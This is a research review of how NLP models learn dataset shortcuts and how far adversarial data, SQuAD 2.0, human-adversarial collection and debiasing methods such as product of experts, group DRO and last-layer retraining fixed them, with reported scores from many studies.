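Few of Bowman's colleagues believed in scale alone. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, including Bowman, surveyed 327 recently published NLP researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem this century. On average, respondents had expected 47% to agree, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. Most (72%) thought the field focused too much on scale, and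 half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure.

The sample was about 5% of the eligible researchers and over-represented the United States, and 31% of respondents worked on interpretability and analysis. The statement about scale was extreme, so a person could reject it and still think that scale had done more for reliability than any deliberate repair. Language models have since improved enormously without hand-built grammar, which counts against the view of the half who thought it necessary. But developers also changed how they train models, for example to make them reason, so the improvement doesn't prove that the 17% who agreed with the statement about scale were right.

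### Four things called scale

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "scale" for several different changes. The effect of adding parameters is the easiest to isolate, because developers often release one model in several sizes. *FLUKE* (2025) edited grade-school maths problems and measured how much the edits affected three sizes of Llama 3.1. On a percentage measure where lower is better, the effect of misspellings fell from 10 at 8 billion parameters to 2 at 70 billion, and was still 2 at 405 billion. For negation edits, the figures were 22, 17 and 18.

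*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found a similarly uneven effect of scale when researchers inserted faults into chains of reasoning. Resistance to mathematical errors, scored from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.4 in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 in those above 500 billion parameters. Unnecessary steps hardly affected models of any size, so larger models had little room to improve.

The amount and choice of data seem to matter more than model size, as the comparison of RoBERTa with BERT suggested. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models that handle both images and text. When only size varied, larger models were on average 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image test. On UrbanCars, which tests reliance on spurious correlations, they did 4.2% worse on the group of images where their performance was lowest. The size and curation of the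 training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did. These are image tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

Instruction training, in which developers train a model on example requests and good answers, can also introduce artifacts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, an open model whose versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were trained on the same examples. When an example request contained "Write a Python function", the answer lacked the usual friendly opening line. After training, all three versions tended to omit that line when a request contained the phrase. The smallest model did so most consistently, but the researchers saw no clear trend with size.

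Reasoning before answering helps with many hard problems. In 2022, Si and colleagues found that writing out the steps raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-step questions from 18% to 25%. But higher accuracy does not necessarily make a model less sensitive to irrelevant cues. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested models that answer from documents supplied by a search system. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were generally less sensitive to irrelevant features of the documents, though not immune. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, was more sensitive than DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on. The DeepSeek comparison covers one pair of models on one task, and much stronger reasoning models have since appeared.

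### What would have happened without diagnosis

Even if more varied data produced most of the gains, people still had to choose the data, and they may have learned what to look for from studies of artifacts. The roboticist Brooks made a more general version of this objection in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton. He argued that a method that needs less of one sort of human ingenuity can require people to apply it elsewhere. With language models, that ingenuity goes into filtering text, writing example answers and deciding which tests a model should pass. If data curation matters as much as the study of vision-language models suggests, diagnosis could have helped considerably.

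Defenders of scale can answer that diagnosis could have influenced later models without actually doing so. BERT's pretraining tasks did not deal with misleading sentences like Jia and Liang's, yet the smaller BERT raised the score on them from 39 to 64. That early gain probably did not require diagnosing SQuAD systems. Sutton would add that researchers have limited time, so even a useful repair may take effort away from a more general method.

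The answer to this view is weaker for later models, because companies reveal much less about how they chose the data. Researchers can train the same model with and without a particular repair, as Awadalla and colleagues did with RXF and FreeLB, but they cannot rerun the history of the field without HANS or the studies of annotators' habits. Training experiments like these would not show whether a diagnosis changed what data a company collected. Showing that would require a record of developers changing their data because of a particular finding.

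Someone who credits diagnosis therefore has to show that it changed a decision, and someone who credits scale alone has to show that developers would have made the same decision without it. In Tülu 3, more parameters were no substitute for better data, and an even larger model trained on the same examples would probably learn the same accidental pattern. To remove the pattern, developers would have to find it in the data or happen to add enough other examples to outweigh it.

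## Did fixes for adversarial reading comprehension hold beyond the test?

As early as 2017, researchers tried to remove a shortcut in reading comprehension by adding training examples that contradict it. The shortcut came from the SQuAD dataset, where every question has an answer somewhere in its paragraph, usually in a sentence worded much like the question. A network can therefore score well by finding the text that best matches the question and picking a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, without checking whether the sentence answers the question.

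### A sentence that resembles an answer

Jia and Liang designed their test, AddSent, to expose this. It adds one sentence to the paragraph and leaves the question and the correct answer alone. Their running example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The added sentence takes four steps:

1. A program changes what the question means. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
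2. The program finds the type of the real answer and looks up a fake answer for it in a fixed list of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

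This leaves up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries each one at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that gives the model its worst score.

Across sixteen published models, the mean F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had developed the method using only four of these models, so they had not tailored it to the other twelve. When they dropped the grammar requirement and searched for any ten words that would confuse a model, the mean score of those four models fell to 6.7.

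People had much less trouble than the models. Crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 on AddSent. Much of that loss comes from keeping the worst of up to five results, which gives people up to five chances to make a careless mistake. With a single version chosen at random, they scored 89.2. When one of the four main models got a question wrong that it had previously got right, its answer came from the inserted sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

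Even the models' successes looked like word matching. Of the questions that the strongest version of BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

### What the retrained network had learned

Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on SQuAD plus distracting sentences generated by the first three steps of AddSent. They left out the crowdworkers' corrections because paying for them on every training example would have cost too much. On these tests, the fix nearly worked. The model's score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary paragraphs fell only slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

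They next changed two details that should not matter to anyone who understands the text. They moved the distractor to the front of the paragraph and used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. On this version the retrained network scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a network without the extra training, so the gain from retraining fell from 35.6 points to 4.9. In training, the distractor had always come last and its fake answer had always come from the same short list. The network had apparently replaced its old shortcut with new ones, ignoring the last sentence and avoiding those answers.

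In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both cues by inserting each distractor at a random point in the paragraph and drawing its fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the same type. They used a stronger network than BiDAF, and distractors made up 20% of its training data. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor last (AddSent) | Distractor first | Distractor at random | First, with new fake answers |
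|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

After the network trained on varied distractors, the position of the distractor sentence no longer mattered. Position had been a more important cue than the fake answers. When Wang and Bansal varied the position but kept the fixed list of fake answers, the network lost only about 3 points on a test with new fake answers.

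They also gave the network extra inputs that marked synonyms and antonyms, since AddSent relies on antonyms. With ordinary training, this raised the AddSent score by only about 2 points, to 44.6. With training on the varied distractors, the AddSent score reached 78.9 and the score on ordinary SQuAD recovered to 84.5. The network seems to have needed training examples in which the answer depends on telling a word from its opposite.

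This repair is better than the first, but all the tests in the table use AddSent's recipe for altering the question, so they don't show how the network would handle a misleading sentence that a person wrote in some other way. It is also unclear whether the repair would have helped the next generation of networks. There was still room for improvement, since XLNet scored 69 on AddSent, below the 77 of Wang and Bansal's older network.

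More general improvements did little for this weakness. *QANet* (2018) introduced a new network design, but when trained without distractors, it only matched the best earlier model on AddSent. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tried a technique from image recognition that uses the network's gradients to find small input changes that would mislead it. Training on these changes improved ordinary scores, but the researchers concluded that the technique was not designed to defend against sentences like AddSent's.

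### Questions without an answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed a cause of the shortcut. If every question has an answer in the paragraph, a model only needs to find the most likely phrase. The paper introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions, and each paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is paired with a paragraph that mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting but doesn't name it. The phrase that looks like an answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the paragraph mentions later.

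The models in the study estimated the probability that a question had no answer, and abstained when it passed a threshold. The best model scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD but 66.3 on the new version, where people scored 89.5. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the decoy the crowdworker had intended.

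These questions were harder to learn than artificial ones. The researchers also trained and tested the models on unanswerable questions that a program produced by either swapping words in SQuAD questions or pairing questions with the wrong paragraph. The best scores on the artificial questions were at least 15 points higher. Models easily learn the patterns in a program's output, as the retrained BiDAF had already shown.

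SQuAD 2.0 gave developers a reason to build models that could abstain, and all three models in the study were older than BERT, so their low scores are weak evidence of how later models would do. A larger doubt is whether abstaining on these questions prepares a model for the ones people really ask. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticised earlier work, including SQuAD 2.0, for treating all unanswerable questions as one kind. It examined 100 unanswerable queries that people had typed into a search engine and found that 20 were not questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) covered 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. Some had no answer because the search had failed to find the right article, and others rested on a false premise. Crowdworkers who read a paragraph and write questions it almost answers produce few like these.

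*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) shared SQuAD 2.0's goal of testing whether models recognise unanswerable questions, but it used 1,032 new ones collected from websites such as Quora. It took some of its answerable questions from the original SQuAD. The SQuAD 2.0 fix doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, because a chatbot has to write that it doesn't know and has no separate output for "unanswerable" on which a developer could set a threshold. Some later systems do decline to answer, but none of this work traces that behaviour to training on SQuAD 2.0.

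### People who try to fool the model

A recipe such as AddSent covers one weakness. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) instead had people look for any weakness, as in ANLI, and kept only the questions that the model got wrong. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

They then trained models on 10,000 questions from one of these sets, or on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD scored 22.1 on the questions people had written to fool RoBERTa. Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised this to 39.9, and training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself raised it only slightly more, to 41.0. Questions written to fool one generation of models could therefore still help the next, which nobody had shown for AddSent's distractors.

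Training BiDAF on questions written to fool it did not help it answer more of them. It scored 11.6 on such questions, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD. The fix worked only if the model was already good enough to learn from hard examples.

Training on adversarial questions also lowered scores on ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on ordinary SQuAD questions after training on SQuAD, but 80.0 after training on questions aimed at BiDAF, 75.1 after training on those aimed at BERT, and 72.1 after training on those aimed at RoBERTa. Adding the full SQuAD training set removed this loss. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, training on questions aimed at BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score from 62.8 to 66.9, but training on questions aimed at RoBERTa lowered it to 61.6.

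SQuAD's workers and Bartolo's differed in whether they faced a model, but they also worked years apart, with different instructions and pay. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment designed to remove such differences. The researchers randomly assigned 741 people to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool ELECTRA, also a pretrained model, and the third wrote questions without trying to fool a model. Everyone worked from the same pool of passages for the same base pay, and those facing a model earned a bonus each time they fooled it. The researchers then compared training sets with the same number of questions about each passage.

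On Bartolo's adversarial questions, adversarial training usually helped. After training on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of the hardest set exactly right, compared with 12.8% after ordinary training. But on nine of twelve other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six the difference was more than 10 percentage points. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it got 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. Adversarial training often helped on DROP, whose questions also came from people trying to beat a model.

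Because people were randomly assigned to tasks, the task itself must have caused the difference. People who earn a bonus for fooling a model tend to repeat whatever works. Those trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about people and dates, which it probably handled well, and more that required arithmetic. Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of the adversarial group's questions was usually better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model.

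Adding the adversarial questions to an existing dataset reduced the disadvantage of training on them alone, but gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar data.

### More questions and more rounds

Human-written questions are expensive, so in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and others used a language model to write additional questions. They trained it on SQuAD and adversarial questions, and used six question-answering models to check its answers. They kept a question if at least five models agreed with the intended answer, corrected the answer if at least two agreed on a different one, and otherwise discarded the question. They trained RoBERTa on 314,811 of these questions, then on human-written ones.

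The researchers then randomly assigned people to different models and paid them for each question that the model got wrong. People fooled the new model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained only on the human-written questions, including the adversarial ones, and 20.7% for one trained on SQuAD alone. The synthetic questions also improved scores on nine of the twelve datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

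This is the best result of any repair for SQuAD-style models, because it held against new people trying to fool the model and on most of the other datasets. It is less clear whether the adversarial style was responsible, since the new model also had several times as much training data. A smaller comparison kept the amount of data fixed and trained RoBERTa only on synthetic questions. RoBERTa scored 6.5 points higher on the hardest adversarial set when the question generator had been trained on adversarial questions as well as SQuAD. Adding still more data to the new model, 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages, slightly raised its average score across the twelve datasets, but people fooled it more often, 12.3% of the time.

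Earlier studies may also have stopped too soon. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) shows mathematically that if training leaves an error rate of about ε on a fixed dataset, three rounds of collecting errors and retraining can reduce it to the order of ε². With an ε of 10%, that is roughly 1%, ignoring constant factors. But this result applies to an idealised process and a single population of examples.

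In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected data from real workers over 20 rounds. They used NLI instead of question answering, and only ten premise paragraphs, so that a model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. For the first four rounds, the first group's data gave the best results. By the twentieth, on a test that experts had written without a model, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's.

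The gain did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and on the MNLI test with unfamiliar genres, all the models scored about the same, including the one the researchers started with. The third group's data also gave the best result for ALBERT, a newer model, but the advantage was smaller, at 85.8% correct compared with 83.1%, or about 16% fewer errors. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

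### Distraction in large language models

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that irrelevant information added to arithmetic word problems could still mislead models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned. But one earlier attack no longer worked on the newer models tested by Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. The attack, from 2019, adds paragraphs that share many words with the question. It had worked well against fine-tuned models but did not lower the scores of Llama-2 or Mixtral.

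Bhuiya and colleagues then wrote more convincing distractors for questions that take two steps to answer, such as who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. The answer in the original material is Adam Dawes. One fake paragraph describes a different 1983 game, by Atari, and another names Jonathan Fields as the creator of that game's 2003 remake. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields". It followed a complete chain of reasoning from the wrong starting point, which is a subtler mistake than choosing the sentence with the most familiar words.

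With two fake paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 79.9. With four, it fell 14.1 points, from 91.1 to 77.0. Cost limited the GPT-4 test to 250 questions, but the weaker GPT-3.5 lost 24.4 points in the main experiment. The fake paragraphs replaced other irrelevant ones, so longer input can't explain the losses. A prompt technique from Shi and colleagues didn't help much. Llama-2-70B lost 19.8 points to the fake paragraphs with the technique, more than it lost without it.

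Longer reasoning has not solved the problem. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave reasoning models from 2025 three kinds of useless material: a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a false text that a language model had written to resemble the question. On questions that require several documents, the false texts lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84.0% to 33.0%. On competition mathematics, its accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%. One likely reason is that a model can work out a mathematical answer itself, but has to rely on the text it is given when the question is about what documents contain.

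The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 5 points on the same multi-document questions. With distractors present, accuracy also declined as models wrote longer chains of reasoning.

Studies of models that handle images found a similar connection between distraction and reasoning. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), accuracy stayed above 97% when distractors accounted for less than a fifth of the attributes a model mentioned in its reasoning, and dropped to almost zero when they accounted for more than half. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), reasoning models generally mentioned distractors more often than the models they were built from, especially in their wrong answers. *Back to the Question* (November 2026) was still investigating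 why irrelevant images impair visual reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also trained small models on a new dataset full of distractors. Before this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 across their tests with false texts. Fine-tuning on the new dataset, the closest equivalent of what Jia and Liang did with BiDAF, lowered the average to 16.7, apparently because the model lost other abilities. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers instead raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for finding the useful information among the distractors raised it to 33.4.

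The added reward also helped a second small model, and it helped with random documents and chats as well as false texts. But Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to make the false texts for training and testing, although the source material differed. BiDAF's gain disappeared when Jia and Liang changed how they made the distractors, and the new method has yet to pass an equivalent test.

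## Did knowing a model's shortcuts lead to training methods that lasted?

Researchers can counter a known shortcut by adding training examples that contradict it, or by keeping the data as it is and reducing how much the shortcut helps the network during training. They developed many debiasing methods of the second kind on natural language inference (NLI), where HANS gave them a precise description of a shortcut and a test for it.

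### Three ways to guess entailment

McCoy and colleagues suspected that networks relied on three rules of thumb. A network using the lexical overlap rule accepts any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. With the subsequence rule, it accepts any unbroken run of those words, and with the constituent rule, it accepts any complete phrase or clause from the premise.

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then used a program to generate 1,000 items from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a network could not reject a hypothesis just because it was odd.

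BERT had scored 84% on MNLI, its training task. The table gives its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | Items where the rule is right (entailment) | Items where the rule is wrong (no entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Crowdworkers found HANS hard too, but their mistakes did not follow this pattern. They correctly labeled 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the non-entailed items. Three linguists averaged 97%.

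BERT usually did badly on items where a rule failed, and its few successes were uneven. For example, a sentence with two clauses joined by a word like "if" or "unless" entails neither clause. BERT got about half the items right when the hypothesis repeated the clause after that word, but none when it repeated the other clause.

McCoy and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by adding 30,000 new items, built from the HANS templates, to the MNLI training data. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. To find out whether it had only memorised the templates, they retrained it with some of them left out. BERT still did well on several of the missing kinds, but it scored 0% on correct inferences such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", therefore "The tourists supported the authors". It had got all of these right before the new items were added.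 The remaining passive sentences in its training data were all cases of no entailment, so it had probably learned to reject any hypothesis that followed a passive.

The repair partly carried over to a test that other researchers had built from comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On items where the correct answer was no entailment, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

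### Giving the easy items to a weaker model

Two groups published nearly the same alternative in 2019: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. The method is called a product of experts, and it has three steps:

1. Train a weak model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a simple classifier that received five measures of how closely the words of the two sentences match.
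2. Freeze the weak model and train the main network alongside it. For each possible label, multiply the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Training tries to make this combined prediction correct.
3. Discard the weak model and use the main network alone.

The combined probability of a label is proportional to p_bias × p_main, the weak model's probability times the main network's. Suppose the weak model detects complete word overlap and gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the main network gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The products are 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives combined probabilities of 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08.

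If entailment is the right answer, the combined prediction is already close. The usual training objective pushes up the network's score for the right label in proportion to how far that label's predicted probability falls short of 1. The gap is 0.16 here, but it would be 0.60 if the main network were training by itself. An item that the shortcut gets right therefore changes the main network little.

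If the right answer is neutral, the combined prediction gives it only 0.08, so the push to raise the network's score for neutral is 0.92, compared with 0.70 in ordinary training. The push to lower its score for entailment is 0.84 instead of 0.40. Items where the shortcut fails therefore count for more in training, and they count most when the weak model is confidently wrong.

He et al. showed that the main network learns nothing from an item if the weak model predicts the correct label with certainty, and trains as usual if the weak model gives every label equal probability. The method therefore needs some items on which the shortcut fails. When they inserted an artificial cue that revealed the label of every training item, the main network had nothing left to learn from.

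A less obvious problem is that the product assumes the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the input once the label is known. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by putting a cue at the start of each hypothesis and a mark at the end that indicated whether the cue was reliable. When the mark indicated that it wasn't, the main network learned to cancel out the weak model's prediction and so acquired the opposite bias. Used alone, it then gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased network would have given it about 33%.

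They fixed this by letting the main network learn how much weight to give the weak model on each item. On some tasks the network set that weight close to zero, which switched the repair off, so they added a penalty to discourage this. They had no suitable data for choosing the penalty's strength, so they chose it using the test sets. The scores for this version are therefore probably too high.

### Large gains on HANS and small ones elsewhere

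With the plain product, Clark and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9%, but its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. They did better on both with a simpler method, reaching 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. They weighted each training item by one minus the probability that the weak model assigned to the right answer, then trained BERT normally on the weighted data.

He and colleagues reported larger gains, measured in F1. This score combines the share of a class's items that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. With a weak model based on word overlap and a few similar features, BERT's F1 for non-entailment rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on the lexical overlap items, from 0.4 to 41.2 on the subsequence items, and from 11.9 to 61.0 on the constituent items. Its F1 for entailment also rose. Deleting the training items that the weak model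 got right worked much worse. BERT then labeled nearly everything in HANS as non-entailment, and its accuracy on MNLI fell to 51.7%.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. He and colleagues trained the debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four, so longer training may explain part of the gain. They also debiased BERT using a weak model that received only the hypothesis and so could not measure overlap, and that version scored even higher on the lexical overlap items, at 79.8. A repair aimed at a different shortcut worked that well, so removing the overlap rule can't be the whole explanation.

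The gains also carried over poorly to another test of the same weakness, the challenge set that adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses. The addition reduces overlap without changing the answer, so a network that relies on overlap should miss many entailments. BERT's F1 for entailment was 19.2 with ordinary training and 15.0 after the repair based on overlap, which He and colleagues considered the most effective on HANS. They suggest, plausibly, that the odd phrase may confuse networks in other ways, though a person who understands the sentence would ignore the phrase.

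Clark and colleagues also tried debiasing on AddSent, the reading comprehension test that adds misleading sentences. The product raised the F1 score of an updated BiDAF from 42.5 to 47.2. The version with learned trust reached 51.8, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The weak model used for these results ignored pronouns and numbers because AddSent's distractors never repeat those from the question, so the researchers were using knowledge of the test as well as of the shortcut. Wang and Bansal had reached 77 by training a different network on varied distractors. Where researchers could generate suitable examples, training on them helped far more than changing the objective. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that such tests are easy to solve with similar training data.

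### The luck of the training run

Clark and colleagues noticed that BERT's results on HANS varied a lot from one training run to the next. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) measured this variation by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS examples with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

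Anyone who ran BERT once with a repair and once without could therefore mistake chance variation for an improvement. The BERT in the original HANS study averaged about 55% over the whole test, while the one Clark and colleagues started from scored 62.4% with no repair. That difference is larger than the 5.5 points they gained from the product. Averages over several runs are more trustworthy, but a developer who releases a single model also needs to know how bad an unlucky run can be, and can't learn that from MNLI scores.

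### Protecting the group with the most errors

A product of experts needs a model of the shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead used labels that record where the shortcut occurs, in a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a network can do badly on a rare kind of item without raising the average much. Group DRO divides the training data into groups and minimises the error of the group that currently has the highest error. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the network does badly on that group.

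MNLI examples fell into six groups, based on their label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) and whether the hypothesis contained a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Because crowdworkers often used these words to write contradictions, only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples were entailments with a negation word.

At first the method hardly helped, because BERT could fit almost every training item, which left no group with a high training error to reduce. It still failed on new items from the rare groups. With training stopped early, the method raised accuracy on the worst of the six groups to 77.7%, from 66.4% under ordinary training, while average accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.4%. Showing BERT each group equally often instead gave 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training.

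Group DRO requires developers to know the shortcut before training and label every training item for it. A program can search for four negation words, but people may have to label subtler shortcuts by hand. The network can still use any shortcut that nobody listed.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to do without most of the labels. They trained a network briefly, collected the training items it got wrong, and then trained a second network on the full data with those items repeated many times. They expected the briefly trained network to have learned mostly the shortcut, and so to get items wrong where the shortcut fails.

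On MNLI, only 2.2% of the collected mistakes came from the worst group, which made up 1.0% of the training data. Even so, accuracy on that group rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

Just Train Twice reduces the labelling needed, but it works well only if someone already knows the shortcut. Liu and colleagues used a smaller validation set with group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst-performing group in a dataset of bird photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

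### Simpler methods came close

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared complicated training methods with well-tuned simple ones. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and used two image datasets and two text datasets. Randomly discarding training items until all groups were the same size gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, close to group DRO's 80.5%. Just Train Twice averaged 74.1%, below the 76.2% from sampling each class equally often, which requires no group labels in training.

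On MNLI, Just Train Twice no longer had an advantage over ordinary training (67.5% compared with 67.6%). Group DRO reached 78.0%, well ahead of the next best method at 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that Group DRO's lead arose because negation words help with only a small proportion of the data. About 7% of the hypotheses contain one. Discarding items until the groups are the same size leaves only about 9,000 of the 206,175, yet BERT trained on those still got 68.9% on the worst group.

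Labels for the shortcut mattered most in the validation set. Without them there, every method's average score dropped by 10 to 24 points, because the researchers could no longer tell which version of a model to keep. Knowing the shortcut therefore helped more with choosing between trained models than with training them.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, offered an explanation for why such simple repairs work. They trained an image network to tell water birds from land birds, using photographs in which 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. Accuracy on the worst group (the pairing of bird and background with the lowest accuracy) was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave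 too much weight to the background. They therefore retrained only that layer, on a small set of images in which bird and background were unrelated. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests and took little computing power.

BERT's failure on swapped subjects and objects looks similar, since other tests suggested that it could tell subjects from objects. But last-layer retraining can only use what a network has already learned. In one experiment, the shortcut was a handwritten digit that always predicted the label, while the intended feature, the difference between a car and a truck, was much harder to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover that feature with high accuracy.

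*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) used a related method that trains the main part of the network and the final classifier on separate portions of the data. The method compared well with group DRO and Just Train Twice on images and text.

### Changing the label with a small edit

Other researchers changed the training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to edit film reviews and NLI items just enough to change the correct label. For example, a reviewer's praise for a film might become criticism, while the plot and genre stayed the same. A network trained on both versions can't use the genre to tell them apart.

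Networks trained on only the original texts or only the revised ones did badly on the other set. Networks trained on both did well on both and relied less on cues such as genre. But the test items came from the same revision process as the training items, so this did not show whether the networks would do better on other data.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared NLI models trained with and without counterfactually revised examples. The training sets were of similar size, so that any benefit from the revisions would not be due simply to having more data. The revisions brought no advantage on other datasets and sometimes made models less robust on challenge sets.

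Joshi and He (2022) examined why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The features that people edit usually are good reasons for the label, but they are only some of the features that matter, and a network can learn the edited ones and neglect the rest. The revisions can also strengthen an old spurious correlation. Someone making a small edit to turn an entailment into a contradiction may well add "not", the habit that created the negation artifact. Joshi and He concluded that the edits need to be more varied, much as Wang and Bansal had found for distractors.

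### Debiasing after BERT

Researchers are still working on these methods, mostly with small models. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared earlier methods with a new one, InterpoLL. Its main experiments used the smaller version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The table gives average accuracy over five runs for some of the methods. The stress tests come from the same collection as the items ending in "and true is true".

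| Training method | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 62.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |

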